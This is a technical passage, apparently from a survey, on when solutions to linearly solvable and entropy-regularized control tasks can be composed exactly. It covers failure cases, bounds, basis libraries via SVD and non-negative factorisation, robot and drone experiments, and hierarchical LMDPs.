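Suppose task A still has no state cost, but task B charges 0.223 for each step in the interior, so that $\exp(q_B) = 1.25$. Task B's desirabilities at states 1, 2 and 3 fall from 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 to 0.094, 0.235 and 0.494. The weighted sum of $z_A$ and $z_B$ is still the exact solution of some problem. Adding the two weighted Bellman equations and dividing by $z$ gives that problem's state cost:

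$$\exp(q(x)) = \sum_k m_k(x)\exp(q_k(x)).$$

With both mixing weights $w_k$ equal to 1, this cost is 0.03 at state 1, 0.08 at state 2 and 0.15 at state 3. A user who wanted a state cost of zero everywhere, or 0.223 everywhere, would not get it. Changing the weights also changes the costs.

Adding solutions computed under different passive dynamics can give an impossible result. Suppose task A uses the level corridor, but task B uses a sloping one where the uncontrolled system steps right with probability 0.6. Then $z_A(2) = 0.5$ and $z_B(2) = 0.692$, which sum to 1.192. This corresponds to a cost-to-go of $-0.18$, which is impossible when no cost is negative. The components must also share one temperature, because $z = \exp(-v/\lambda)$ depends on it.

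Discounting breaks the rule as well. With a discount factor $\gamma$, exponentiating the Bellman equation raises the next state's desirability to the power $\gamma$, and a power of a sum differs from the sum of the powers. For example, suppose an ending gives a reward of 0 in task A and $-4$ in task B. At temperature 1 and with weights of one half, the composite reward is $\log(0.5 + 0.5\exp(-4)) = -0.675$. If an agent with no choices reaches this ending after ten steps and $\gamma = 0.9$, the composite task has a value of $-0.235$ at the start, but combining the two discounted component values gives $-0.472$.

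In tasks that never end, the controller can instead minimise the average cost per step. In *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, Dvijotham and Todorov show that the Bellman equation for this objective is an eigenvalue problem with a unique positive solution, up to scale. Such tasks have no boundary on which final costs could differ, so the paper's composition theorem covers only first-exit and fixed-duration problems.

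### Matching noise and control cost in continuous time

In continuous time, the assumption about randomness becomes a condition on two matrices. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the noise per unit time, and let the controller pay $\tfrac12 u^\top R u$ for a force $u$ that moves the system through $B$. The matrix $G = BR^{-1}B^\top$ then measures how cheaply the controller can push in each direction. In the previous section's Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, both matrices equalled $\sigma^2BB^\top$. When they are set separately, substituting $v = -\lambda\log z$ leaves one remainder that does not become linear in $z$:

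$$\frac{\lambda}{2z^2}\,\nabla z^\top(\Sigma - \lambda G)\,\nabla z.$$

The remainder is zero for every $z$ only if $\Sigma = \lambda G$. *The response field approach to path integral control* (2026) gives this as the key condition for path integral control, the continuous-time branch of the theory. The condition must hold with the same positive $\lambda$ at all states and times.

If the noise is independent across directions, with variance $\sigma_i^2$ and control penalty $r_i$ in direction $i$, the product $r_i\sigma_i^2$ must be the same in every direction. A direction with four times the noise variance must therefore have a quarter of the control penalty. Some $\lambda$ always works in one dimension, but the condition is restrictive in several. Anderson, Das and Tanaka (2026) write in *Bound-Optimized Task Choice for Path Integral Control* that practical problems rarely satisfy it, particularly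 in aerospace. Noise in a direction that no actuator can reach violates the condition whatever the control penalty.

Even when the condition holds, the designer cannot choose $\lambda$ freely, because the noise and the penalty on control determine it. Kappen's *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* describes noise as playing the role of temperature and identifies a critical noise level at which optimal behaviour changes qualitatively.

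More noise also changes the composite task, even if the component goals and weights stay the same. For general $\lambda$, the final costs combine as $-\lambda\log\sum_k w_k\exp(-f_k/\lambda)$. An ending that costs 0 in one task and 4 in the other, with weights of one half, has a composite cost of 0.675 at $\lambda = 1$. Quadrupling the noise variance with the control penalty unchanged raises $\lambda$ to 4 and the composite cost to 1.52.

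### The rule for agents that choose actions

Van Niekerk and colleagues proved a composition theorem for entropy-regularized agents in their 2018 workshop paper. The tasks share their states, actions, reference policy and deterministic transitions. There is no discounting, and each run ends in an absorbing set, the counterpart of the boundary. The rewards $r_k$ differ only on that set, where the composite reward is $r = \tau\log\sum_k w_k\exp(r_k/\tau)$, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. The composite soft Q-function is then

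$$Q(s,a) = \tau\log\sum_k w_k\exp(Q_k(s,a)/\tau)$$

for every state and action.

The proof works with $Z_k(s,a) = \exp(Q_k(s,a)/\tau)$. Let $s'$ be the one state to which action $a$ leads from $s$. Exponentiating the soft Bellman equation gives

$$Z_k(s,a) = \exp(r(s,a)/\tau)\sum_{a'}\bar\pi(a'|s')\,Z_k(s',a').$$

Outside the absorbing set, the reward factor is the same for every task and the right-hand side of the optimality equation is linear in $Z_k$. The weighted sum of the $Z_k$ therefore satisfies the same equation, and it has the required values on the absorbing set. Van Niekerk and colleagues sketch an argument that the equation has only one bounded solution under standard conditions for tasks that end, so the weighted sum must be the optimum.

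The optimal policies mix as they do in the linearly solvable case. The share of policy $k$ at state $s$ is proportional to $w_k\exp(V_k(s)/\tau)$.

Determinism matters at the moment of exponentiation. When an action has several possible outcomes, the Bellman equation first averages $V_k(s')$ over them, so exponentiating gives

$$Z_k(s,a) = \exp(r(s,a)/\tau)\prod_{s'}\big[\exp(V_k(s')/\tau)\big]^{P(s'|s,a)}.$$

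This product is a geometric mean over outcomes, and a sum of geometric means generally differs from the geometric mean of the sums. If only one outcome is possible, the product has a single factor with exponent 1, so the equation is linear again.

Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni (2023), in *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds*, give another proof that does not require the weights to sum to 1. They start from an arbitrary guess $\hat Q$ and its soft maximum over actions, $\hat V$. The error $Q^* - \hat Q$ is itself the optimal soft Q-function of a corrective task with reward

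$$\Delta(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma E[\hat V(s')] - \hat Q(s,a).$$

If $\Delta$ is zero everywhere, the guess is exact. On the absorbing set, rewards and values are equal, so the same formula must combine the Q-functions and the final rewards. Many formulas meet that requirement but leave $\Delta$ non-zero elsewhere. The weighted log-sum-exp makes $\Delta$ zero at every state when transitions are deterministic.

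The same construction gives bounds when the guess is wrong. For a discounted task, Adamczyk and colleagues show that

$$\frac{\gamma\inf\Delta}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; Q^*(s,a) - r(s,a) - \gamma E[\hat V(s')] \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\sup\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

These bounds hold for random transitions too. Finding the extremes of $\Delta$ over a continuous space is usually intractable, so the paper's neural-network experiments use the extremes over a batch of recorded experience, which gives only approximate bounds.

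### What happens at low temperature

Let $Q_{\max}$ be the largest of the component Q-values at some state and action. Factoring it out of the composition rule gives

$$Q = Q_{\max} + \tau\log\sum_k w_k\exp\big((Q_k - Q_{\max})/\tau\big).$$

The remaining sum is at least the weight of the best component and at most 1. If that weight is positive, the sum's logarithm stays bounded, so $\tau$ times the logarithm vanishes as the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero, leaving only $Q_{\max}$.

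The table shows the effect for component Q-values of $-1$ and $-2$, held fixed while the temperature changes.

| Temperature | Weights 0.1 and 0.9 | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $-1.84$ | $-1.07$ |
| 0.1 | $-1.23$ | $-1.01$ |
| 0.01 | $-1.02$ | $-1.00$ |

In a real problem, the component Q-values also change with the temperature. Van Niekerk and colleagues show that they rise towards the ordinary, unregularized Q-values as the KL penalty shrinks, so in the limit the composition is the maximum over the ordinary Q-functions.

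A weight $w_k$ adds $\tau\log w_k$ to its goal's final reward, and this amount goes to zero as the temperature $\tau$ does. At low temperature, a user who prefers one goal therefore has to change its final reward and solve that component again. Van Niekerk and colleagues describe a trade-off between interpolating among stored Q-functions, which needs a positive temperature, and having a nearly deterministic policy.

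### A gamble that breaks the rule

Adamczyk and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to random transitions, but the formula itself fails in the following example. An agent has one action, which leads to goal 1 or goal 2 with equal probability. Task 1 gives a final reward of 0 at goal 1 and $-4$ at goal 2, and task 2 swaps these rewards. The temperature is 1 and both weights are one half.

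Each component task is worth $-2$ on average, so the rule gives

$$\log\big(0.5\exp(-2) + 0.5\exp(-2)\big) = -2.$$

In the composite task, however, both goals have the same final reward, $\log(0.5 + 0.5\exp(-4)) = -0.675$. The agent is certain to receive it, so this is also the true value. The stored Q-values reflect that each task gives a low reward half the time, but not that one task's reward is high exactly when the other's is low. In the notation of Adamczyk and colleagues, $\Delta$ is 1.325 for this action, which is the whole error.

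The error in this example grows as the temperature falls. In the zero-temperature limit, the composite reward is 0 at both goals, but the maximum of the two stored Q-values is still $-2$.

The error can change the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent can also choose a safe action that leads to a third ending, with a reward of $-1$ in both tasks and therefore in the composite. If the reference policy picks each action half the time, the optimal policy takes the gamble with probability 0.58 and has value $-0.82$. A policy based on the composed Q-values takes it with probability 0.27 and has value $-1.02$.

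Random transitions can only make the rule underestimate the optimal value. Log-sum-exp is convex, so by Jensen's inequality its value at the average outcome is at most its average value over outcomes. Applying the Bellman equation once to the composed Q-function therefore raises it or leaves it unchanged, and repeated applications bring it up to the true optimum. The same argument shows that the composed policy earns at least the value the formula predicts, provided its runs end. In the example, the predicted value is $-1.38$, below the $-1.02$ that the policy achieves.

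Randomness causes an error only when an action's possible outcomes favour one goal over another. If each possible outcome raises or lowers the value of every component by the same amount, the log-sum-exp moves by that amount too, and the rule remains exact for that action.

### Restoring linearity with an optimistic objective

Bhole and colleagues locate the problem in how the objective treats chance. They let the agent optimise over an artificial transition model as well as its policy, and they penalise departures from the reference policy and from the true transitions separately. With temperatures $\tau_P$ for the policy and $\tau_S$ for the transitions, their equations in terms of rewards are

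$$V(s) = \tau_P\log\sum_a\bar\pi(a|s)\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau_P),$$
$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \tau_S\log E\big[\exp(V(s')/\tau_S)\big].$$

As $\tau_S$ grows without limit, the artificial model has to match the true one, and the second equation becomes the ordinary average used in entropy-regularized reinforcement learning. When $\tau_P = \tau_S = \tau$, both equations use the same exponential, and

$$\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau) = \exp(r(s,a)/\tau)\,E\big[\exp(V(s')/\tau)\big].$$

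This is linear even with random transitions, so solutions add exactly. In the gamble, each component is now worth $-0.675$ instead of $-2$, and the rule combines the two into $-0.675$, the correct value for the composite.

The composition is exact, but for a risk-seeking objective that many users would not choose. The agent evaluates each action as if it could make lucky outcomes more likely, although it cannot. When task 1 is solved on its own with the safe action available, the agent takes the gamble with probability 0.58, even though the gamble earns $-2$ on average and the safe action earns $-1$. An ordinary entropy-regularized agent would take it with probability 0.27.

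In a deterministic environment the artificial model has nothing to change, so the risk-seeking and ordinary objectives coincide. This is why the theorem of van Niekerk and colleagues holds there.

Bhole and colleagues show that an agent can reduce the effect of the policy penalty by solving the problem repeatedly, each time with its latest policy as the new reference. This brings the agent closer to optimizing the risk-seeking objective without a policy penalty, rather than the ordinary expected cost. But if each component goes through this process separately, each ends up with its own reference policy, and the tasks no longer meet the theorem's conditions for composition.

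### Other attitudes to risk

Linearity does not always require risk-seeking. The family of problems in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, whose rule for final costs appeared in the previous section, has an index $\alpha$ that sets the attitude to risk. Positive values penalise variability in the total cost, negative values reward it, and $\alpha = 0$ gives the usual LMDP. The control cost changes from the KL divergence to a Rényi divergence, a generalisation of it:

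$$D_\alpha(p\,\|\,u) = \frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\log\sum_{x'}p(x'|x)^\alpha\,u(x'|x)^{1-\alpha}.$$

For $\alpha$ other than 1, the function $z = \exp((\alpha-1)v)$ satisfies the linear equation $\exp((1-\alpha)q)\,z = E_p[z(x')]$. The sum of solutions with the same passive dynamics and state cost is therefore also a solution.

Throughout the family, the optimal controller is proportional to $p\exp(-v) = p\,z^{1/(1-\alpha)}$. When $\alpha = 0$, the exponent is 1 and the composite controller is a mixture of the component controllers with weights that follow directly from $z$. For any other $\alpha$, one has to add the functions $z_k$ first and compute the controller from the sum.

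For positive $\alpha$, Dvijotham and Todorov interpret the problem as a game. The controller proposes transition probabilities, and an adversary then picks the actual ones, subject to a KL penalty for departing from the proposal. The adversary becomes stronger as $\alpha$ rises. At $\alpha = 1$, its best response restores the passive dynamics exactly, so the controller cannot change where the system goes.

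The case $\alpha = 1$ is also the only one in which Dvijotham and Todorov's theorem allows the components to have different state costs. These combine as a weighted sum, as the final costs do. If the weights sum to 1, the composite controller is the normalised product of the component controllers, each raised to the power of its weight.

Dvijotham and Todorov tested small values of $\alpha$ on a simulated point mass whose cost is lower near the tops of two hills, one taller and steeper than the other. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the controller kept the mass mostly on the lower, broader hill, where a disturbance is less likely to push it down. With $\alpha = -0.1$, the mass spent more time on the taller hill, and with $\alpha = 0$ it divided its time almost equally. The paper leaves open whether their family contains every linearly solvable control problem.

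### Bounds when the noise does not match

A designer who cannot change the noise or the control cost can replace the problem with a nearby one that satisfies $\Sigma = \lambda G$. The solution to this new problem then bounds the true optimal cost. For example, suppose two directions have noise variances of 1 and 4 and the same control cost, so that $G$ is the identity matrix.

Chertkov (2026), in *How suboptimal is my stochastic network controller allowed to be?*, makes the problem easier by adding fictitious control, a method he calls control completion. In the example, this would mean keeping $\lambda = 1$ and raising the second entry of $G$ from 1 to 4. The controller could still do everything it could before, at no higher cost, so the optimal cost of the completed problem is a lower bound on that of the original. The method works even when noise acts where there is no actuator, provided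 noise is present in every direction the real controller can push.

Chertkov also considers reducing the second noise variance from 4 to 1, which he calls noise deflation. Deflation can give a tighter bound than completion, but the result is a valid lower bound only if the resulting cost-to-go satisfies a curvature condition in the directions with reduced noise. That condition is hard to verify for nonlinear systems.

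Anderson and colleagues instead add noise or raise the control cost until the two match, which makes the problem harder and gives an upper bound on the optimal cost. In the example, their method could raise the first noise variance from 1 to 4. It searches over all such replacements for the lowest bound and evaluates them from a single set of simulated paths. They tested it on a linear-quadratic problem. Chertkov points out that their formulation assumes noise acts only in directions the controller can reach.

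Chertkov applied completion to a standard 118-node model of a power grid after a sudden loss of demand. With equal noise at every node, the bound showed that the cost of a simple generator controller was at most 2.8 per cent above the optimum. With unequal noise and uniform control penalties, the gap was 39 per cent. Setting lower penalties where noise was larger, while keeping total control authority the same, reduced the gap to 1.2 per cent.

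The last two figures are for different control problems, because the control penalty is part of the objective. Chertkov notes that the data cannot show whether the 39 per cent reflects a loose bound or a poor controller. All the bounds are simulation estimates, and the estimated lower bound tends to be slightly too high, which makes the controller look closer to optimal than it is.

Completion extends to composite tasks without new simulation. Because the completed problem is linearly solvable, the desirability functions of components that share its dynamics and running cost add exactly. If $\psi_k$ is the desirability of component $k$ in the completed problem, then $-\lambda\log\sum_k w_k\psi_k$ is a lower bound on the cost of the real composite task. The bound is loose when the completed solution relies heavily on the fictitious control. The optimal controller for the completed problem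 may also require forces that the real actuators cannot produce.

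## How many solved tasks are needed to cover the others?

Composition saves work when the solutions to a small library of component tasks can be combined to solve many other tasks. When the conditions of the composition theorem hold, linear algebra determines how many components the library needs.

### One component per exit

The linear Bellman equation has an explicit solution, which Todorov writes as

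$$z_I = G z_B, \qquad G = \big(\mathrm{diag}(\exp(q_I)) - P_{II}\big)^{-1}P_{IB}.$$

Here $z_I$ and $z_B$ again list the desirabilities of the interior and boundary states. The matrices $P_{II}$ and $P_{IB}$ contain the passive probabilities of moving from an interior state to interior and boundary states, respectively. The matrix $G$ maps boundary values to interior values, much as a Green's function does for a linear differential equation. It depends only on the passive dynamics and the state costs, so all tasks in the library share it.

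Each column of $G$ is the solution to a task in which one exit has zero cost and all others have infinite cost. In the corridor with exits at 0 and 4, the two columns are the functions $1 - x/4$ and $x/4$ from the earlier example.

A library with one such component per exit covers every possible final cost. Each component's weight is $\exp(-f(b))$, where $f(b)$ is the new task's cost at that component's exit. Saxe, Earle and Rosman (2017), in *Hierarchy Through Composition with Multitask LMDPs*, give the example of a robot that can navigate to each of ten rooms. Composing these ten stored solutions lets it reach the closer room of any pair, which would otherwise require 45 further policies. The same ten solutions also cover all larger sets of rooms and any preferences among them.

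Sometimes fewer components than exits are enough. For example, if two exits can be reached only from the same interior state, their columns in $G$ are proportional, and one component covers both. In general, the number of components needed to cover every final cost is the rank of $G$, the number of its linearly independent columns. A library of $K$ components whose rank is lower than that of $G$ covers only a subspace of boundary values.

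### Finding the weights for a new task

*Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (Saxe, Earle and Rosman, 2016) organises such a library into a module called the multitask LMDP. It has two matrices, each with one column per component. The task basis matrix $Z_B$ lists each component's desirabilities at the exits, and the desirability basis matrix $Z_I$ lists its solution at the interior states, so $Z_I = G Z_B$. Given a new task with boundary values $z_B$, the agent looks for weights $w$ with $z_B = Z_B w$. If such weights exist, the new task's solution at the interior states is $Z_I w$, and the optimal controller follows from it without further planning.

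A new task need not resemble any solved task, provided it lies in the span of the solved tasks. Saxe and colleagues contrast this with successor features, whose guarantee for a new task depends on how close its rewards are to those of a solved task.

For a task outside the span, the module finds the weights that minimise $\|z_B - Z_B w\|$, subject to $Z_B w \ge 0$ at every exit. The constraint is needed because a desirability is an exponential, so it cannot be negative.

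An example with three doors shows what the approximation does. One component has desirabilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 at the left, middle and right doors, and the other has 0, 0.5 and 1. The new task allows only the middle door, which means desirabilities of 0, 1 and 0. The best weights are one third each, which give a desirability of one third at every door. The resulting controller is optimal for a task in which all three doors are equally good.

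In practice, Saxe and colleagues compute the weights with a pseudoinverse, a standard least-squares formula, and then set any negative weights to zero. This can produce the wrong controller even for a task that the library covers exactly. In the corridor, for example, task B, which allows only exit 4, needs a weight of 1 on the either-exit solution and $-1$ on task A's. Setting the negative weight to zero leaves the either-exit controller, which treats both exits as equally good.

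If the fitted final cost is within $\delta$ of the requested one at every exit, the cost-to-go is within $\delta$ of the correct value at every state. This is because $G$ has no negative entries, so multiplying each boundary value by some factor between $\exp(-\delta)$ and $\exp(\delta)$ changes every interior value by a factor in the same range. Least squares does not minimise this $\delta$, because it penalises absolute errors in $z$, whereas an error in cost corresponds to a relative error in $z$.

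Saxe and colleagues demonstrate the module on a simulated two-joint arm whose state is the shoulder and elbow angles. Each component task is to reach a particular pair of angles. The new task is to bring the hand anywhere inside a rectangle, so it rewards every pair of angles that puts the hand there. A weighted combination of the stored solutions gives a controller for the rectangle without any training on it. The same components can also be combined for other shapes, such as a cross or a circle, as long as there are enough of them to represent the shape.

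### A smaller basis from singular values

Continuous problems may have thousands of exits once someone has placed them on a grid. Todorov reduces the number of components with singular value decomposition (SVD), which gives the best approximation of a matrix, in the least-squares sense, for a given rank $R$:

$$G \approx U S V^\top.$$

The columns of $V$ are the boundary values of $R$ component tasks, and the columns of $U$, scaled by the singular values in $S$, are their solutions. Because the columns of $V$ are orthonormal, the weights for a new task are $V^\top z_B$.

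Constructing this basis requires no assumption about which tasks will come up. If the user knows that the final costs will belong to some family $f(x,\theta)$, a second version of the method picks $K$ values of the parameter $\theta$ and places the corresponding boundary values $\exp(-f(x,\theta_k))$ in the columns of a matrix $\Phi$. It then decomposes $G\Phi$, which has $K$ columns instead of the one per exit in $G$.

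Todorov tested the second version on a point that drifts and diffuses inside a disc. The disc contains an L-shaped obstacle that the point can hit without penalty but cannot enter, and a constant state cost penalises time spent in the disc. The grid has 24,520 interior and 4,163 boundary states. Each of the 200 tasks specifies a different direction in which the point should leave the disc, and the directions are evenly spaced. Todorov compared the exact solution for one direction with two approximations, one using 70 components and one using 40.

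Both approximations reproduced $z$ well, and $z$ looked perfect even with far fewer components. The cost-to-go $v = -\log z$ was harder to approximate. Near the boundary, the approximate $z$ was negative in places, which left $v$ undefined there.

Much of the difficulty in this test comes from the wide range of final costs. The cost is zero in the desired direction, about 10 at an angle of 45 degrees from it, and close to 13 over most of the rest of the edge. The desirability $z$ therefore falls from 1 to about $2.3 \times 10^{-6}$. An error of $-10^{-6}$ is negligible where $z$ is 1, but it raises the cost-to-go by about 0.6 where $z$ is smallest. An error of $-3 \times 10^{-6}$ there makes $z$ negative.

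The errors concentrate near the boundary because random motion averages out fine detail. In a disc with no drift, obstacle or state cost, a boundary pattern with $n$ oscillations around the edge is multiplied by $r^n$ at a fraction $r$ of the radius. A pattern with 20 oscillations retains 12 per cent of its strength at nine tenths of the radius, but only about a millionth at half the radius. Such patterns have small singular values, so the approximation drops them. This causes little error deep inside the disc but more near the edge, where a trajectory will probably leave through one of the few nearby exits.

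Todorov concludes that a small number of components gives near-optimal controllers in most of the state space, but that accuracy at the boundary requires more of them. The test supports this for one exit direction, though it compares the solutions rather than the controllers' costs. Where $z$ is negative, the control law can produce negative probabilities, so a user would need a fallback controller there. Todorov suggests restricting the decomposition to positive components, which would also be more localised.

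### Components that stay positive

Earle, Saxe and Rosman (2017), in *Hierarchical Subtask Discovery With Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*, use a decomposition of this kind. They start from the desirability basis matrix of a large set of tasks and approximate it as

$$Z_I \approx D W,$$

where neither $D$ nor $W$ has negative entries. The $k$ columns of $D$ are the new components, and $W$ contains the weights that rebuild each original task from them. Any combination with non-negative weights is then non-negative too, so the approximation cannot produce the negative desirabilities that occurred in the disc.

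The components are easier to interpret than those from SVD. In a grid world of nested rooms, Earle and colleagues computed decompositions with 4, 9 and 16 components. These mostly corresponded to whole rooms or groups of rooms, whereas many other methods for finding subtasks pick out doorways. A component can correspond to a whole region because the method does not require a subtask to have a single goal state.

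The method was also applied to the standard taxi problem, in which a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid collects a passenger from one of four locations and delivers them to another. The passenger is either at one of the four locations or in the taxi, so there are 125 states. With five components, the method found one subtask for each of the passenger's five possible positions, regardless of where the taxi was. To take a passenger from A to B, the agent first gives weight to the subtask "passenger in the taxi" and then to "passenger at B".

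The user must choose $k$. Earle and colleagues propose using the smallest $k$ at which adding another component reduces the error by less than the previous addition did. In the taxi problem this gives five, which matches the number of passenger positions. But if each added component reduces the error by less than the one before, right from the start, the rule stops at the first $k$ it can test, even if the error is still large.

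Under the positivity constraint, the columns of $D$ need not satisfy the linear Bellman equation, and a controller computed from them may not be optimal for any final cost. The columns of an SVD basis do satisfy it because they are exact combinations of solved tasks. The columns of $D$ also depend on the tasks in $Z_I$. This helps if future tasks resemble those in $Z_I$, but a basis learned from trips between rooms may work poorly for tasks within one room.

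The choice of error measure also matters. Earle and colleagues allow a family of measures and use a form of KL divergence in their rooms and taxi demonstrations. The family also includes the Itakura–Saito divergence, which depends only on the ratio between the true and approximate desirabilities. It therefore measures the error in the cost-to-go, the quantity that caused difficulty in the disc.

### Combining learned controllers on a walking robot

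The matrix $G$ is not known exactly for a physical robot. Uchibe and Doya (2014) learned the desirability functions from experience and combined them on a four-legged robot in *Combining learned controllers to achieve new goals based on linearly solvable MDPs*. Uchibe (2016) describes the experiment in detail in *Forward and Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based on Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes*.

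The method represents each desirability function as a weighted sum of fixed features $\phi(x)$ and finds the feature weights by least squares. From recorded movements, it builds a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$:

$$A = \sum_t \phi_t\,(\phi_t - \exp(-q_t)\,\phi_{t+1})^\top, \qquad b = \sum \phi_{\text{end}}\exp(-f(x_{\text{end}})).$$

The feature weights are $A^{-1}b$. All the tasks share $A$, which contains the movements and state costs, and only $b$ depends on the final cost. Similarly, in $z_I = Gz_B$, all the tasks share $G$ and only $z_B$ depends on the final cost, but $G$ is computed from a model, while $A$ is built from data.

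The robot had motors at its hips and springs at its knees. Its state was its four hip angles and its position on the floor. A rhythm generator supplied basic leg movements, which kept the robot from falling early in training, and the learned controller added corrections to them. The three component tasks were to walk to a red, a green and a blue landmark, respectively. The composite task was to walk to the midpoint between the blue and green landmarks, with weights of 0.86 for the blue and green tasks and 0 for the red one.

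Uchibe compared four controllers:

- The **composite controller** came from the stored solutions alone. It stopped at different places from the controller trained on the new task.
- The **composite controller with further training** replaced the rhythm generator with the composite controller and continued learning. It ended with a distribution of stopping places similar to that of the controller trained from scratch, and it learned faster.
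- The **controller trained from scratch** learned the composite task without using the stored solutions.
- The **value-weighted controller** came from a weighted sum of cost-to-go functions instead of desirability functions. Its stopping places were far from those of the controller trained from scratch.

Uchibe attributes the composite controller's error to robot dynamics that did not exactly follow the assumed equation and to learned desirability functions that were only approximate. The three components also could not reproduce a simple quadratic cost centred on the midpoint. The experiment therefore supports composition as a starting point for learning, as Uchibe and Doya also describe it, but not as a substitute for learning on this robot.

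### Teams of drones

The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents in a team. Nine drones on a grid of 25 cells have about 3.8 trillion joint positions. *Distributed Algorithms for Linearly-Solvable Optimal Control in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* reduces this number by giving each agent a smaller problem that includes only itself and its neighbours in a communication network. If the nine drones form a line, each problem involves at most three drones and therefore at most 15,625 joint positions.

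Each agent solves its local problem and carries out only its own part of the solution. The team's behaviour is generally suboptimal unless every agent communicates with every other, because each local problem leaves out how neighbours respond to agents further away. Composition is exact within a local problem that meets the theorem's conditions. Two groups with the same dynamics, costs and states can share one library of components.

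Song and colleagues tested their Gaussian weighting rule on a 5-by-5 grid with three simulated drones, two of which had to fly close together. The library contained two team tasks. The pair had to reach cell (2,2) in one task and (3,3) in the other, while the third drone had to reach (4,5) or (5,4). The new task sent the pair to (2,3) and the third drone to (5,5). Each new target was equally far from the two old ones, so both components had a weight of one half. The composite controller reached the new targets after some initial back-and-forth, with far less computation than solving the task from scratch.

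A test in continuous space was less successful. The component tasks had targets at (35,28) and (35,14), and the new target was at (35,20). The drones missed it, but Song and colleagues brought the error within a tolerance circle by tuning parameters and selecting control actions over several runs. They attribute the miss to applying time-dependent control laws computed in advance.

The set-up suggests two further causes. The running cost included each drone's distance from its own target, so it differed between the components and the composition theorem no longer applied. The weights were also extremely uneven. The new target was 8 units from one old target and 6 from the other, which for a single drone gives weights proportional to $\exp(-32)$ and $\exp(-18)$. The rule therefore gave the target at (35,14) about 1.2 million times the weight of the other.

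### The cost of building the library

Composition reduces the number of tasks to solve, but each component still needs a value at every state. Adding a third joint to Todorov's two-joint arm, at the same resolution, would raise the number of states from about 20 million to about 50 billion.

Solving many components together takes less computation than solving them separately, because they all use the same matrix. A computer can factorise that matrix once and reuse the result for each new final cost. Storage still grows with every component. For the disc, the full matrix $G$ has about 102 million entries, while $G\Phi$ for 200 exit directions has 4.9 million.

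With matrix factorisation, Earle and colleagues also have to solve a whole set of tasks before they can extract a smaller basis from the solutions. The agent then has fewer functions to store, and it can reuse them for new tasks that the basis covers.

Learned features avoid the need for a grid, but they introduce approximation errors like those on the walking robot. Saxe and colleagues instead stack multitask modules into levels, so that the higher levels plan over fewer states.

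## Can hierarchies of composed tasks stay optimal?

Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits a large task into subtasks with fewer states. A taxi agent, for example, can learn to drive to each of four stands while a higher level learns which stand to drive to next. Splitting the task speeds up learning, but the resulting controller is often worse than one computed for the whole task. In linearly solvable problems, the higher level can combine subtasks instead of choosing one, which offers a way to avoid this loss.

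### Why subtasks usually lose the optimum

The best way to carry out a subtask depends on what happens after it ends. Suppose a robot can leave a room by a near door, two steps away, or a far door, four steps away. The goal is ten steps from the near door and three from the far one. If the subtask only rewards leaving the room quickly, the robot takes the near door and needs 12 steps in total, when the far door would have taken 7.

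MAXQ, a standard method for building hierarchies, guarantees only recursive optimality, which means that each subtask's policy is optimal for that subtask. The 12-step route is recursively optimal. A designer can fix the example by creating one subtask per door and letting the higher level choose between them. But the robot then has to commit to a door, which raises its cost when movement is random. In the earlier corridor with exit costs of 0 and 2, a controller committed to the zero-cost exit had a cost of 0.693 from the middle state, while the optimum was 0.566.

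*Abstraction-Refinement for Hierarchical Probabilistic Models* (2022) shows that separately optimal subtask policies combine into an optimal policy for the whole task if each part of the state space leads to only one successor state. In that case, no subtask involves a tradeoff between different end states. The condition excludes any subtask that can either succeed or fail, because it has two successor states.

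Learning both levels at once causes a further problem. *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that each level's transition probabilities depend on the other level's policy, so each level learns in an environment that keeps changing. The designer also chooses the lower level's reward, and a poor choice can make the subtasks inconsistent with the overall goal.

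### Subtasks as moves in a larger problem

*Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson and Gómez, 2016) adapts MAXQ by making every task in the hierarchy an LMDP. In a state where a parent task has $n$ ordinary moves and $m$ subtasks available, the passive dynamics give each subtask a probability of $1/(n+m)$. Calling a subtask counts as a single transition to the state where the subtask ends, and the reward for that transition is the subtask's value.

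Rewards now depend on the transition as well as the state, but the equation for the desirability function remains linear:

$$z(s) = \sum_{s'} p(s'|s)\exp(R(s,s')/\lambda)\,z(s').$$

When a subtask can end in several states, Jonsson and Gómez use composition. They solve one component task for each end state, with a final reward of zero at that state and the same negative reward at the others, and add the solutions with equal weights.

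To learn these functions from experience, they extend Todorov's Z-learning. After a move from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ with reward $r_t$, Z-learning updates its estimate with a learning rate $\alpha$:

$$\hat z(s_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\hat z(s_t) + \alpha\exp(r_t/\lambda)\,\hat z(s_{t+1}).$$

This rule is correct when the moves come from the passive dynamics, but a random walk may take a long time to find a distant goal. An agent that instead follows its current policy $\hat u$ has to multiply the last term by $p(s_{t+1}|s_t)/\hat u(s_{t+1}|s_t)$. Since $\hat u$ is proportional to $p\,\hat z$, the sampled value $\hat z(s_{t+1})$ cancels, and the last term becomes $\alpha\exp(r_t/\lambda)\,E_p[\hat z(s')]$.

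The average in this expression does not depend on which policy produced the move. The agent can therefore use one move to update every subtask that shares the same dynamics, provided it knows the passive dynamics in the current state. At the top of the hierarchy, the agent samples a subtask, runs it until it ends and treats the accumulated reward as the reward for a single step.

Jonsson and Gómez tested the method on a large version of the taxi problem with four navigation subtasks. They report 3,125 states, which fits a 25-by-25 grid, but they describe the grid as 15-by-15. In the navigation subtasks, corrected Z-learning learned faster than Q-learning, even when only Q-learning shared experience between subtasks. Z-learning's advantage was smaller in the full task.

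The second test problem, with about 75,000 states and six navigation subtasks, was a guided vehicle that carries parts between a warehouse and two machines. Jonsson and Gómez measured how many finished assemblies the vehicle delivered per time step. Z-learning converged faster than Q-learning, but to a suboptimal policy. Jonsson and Gómez report learning curves for both problems but no overall speed-up factor.

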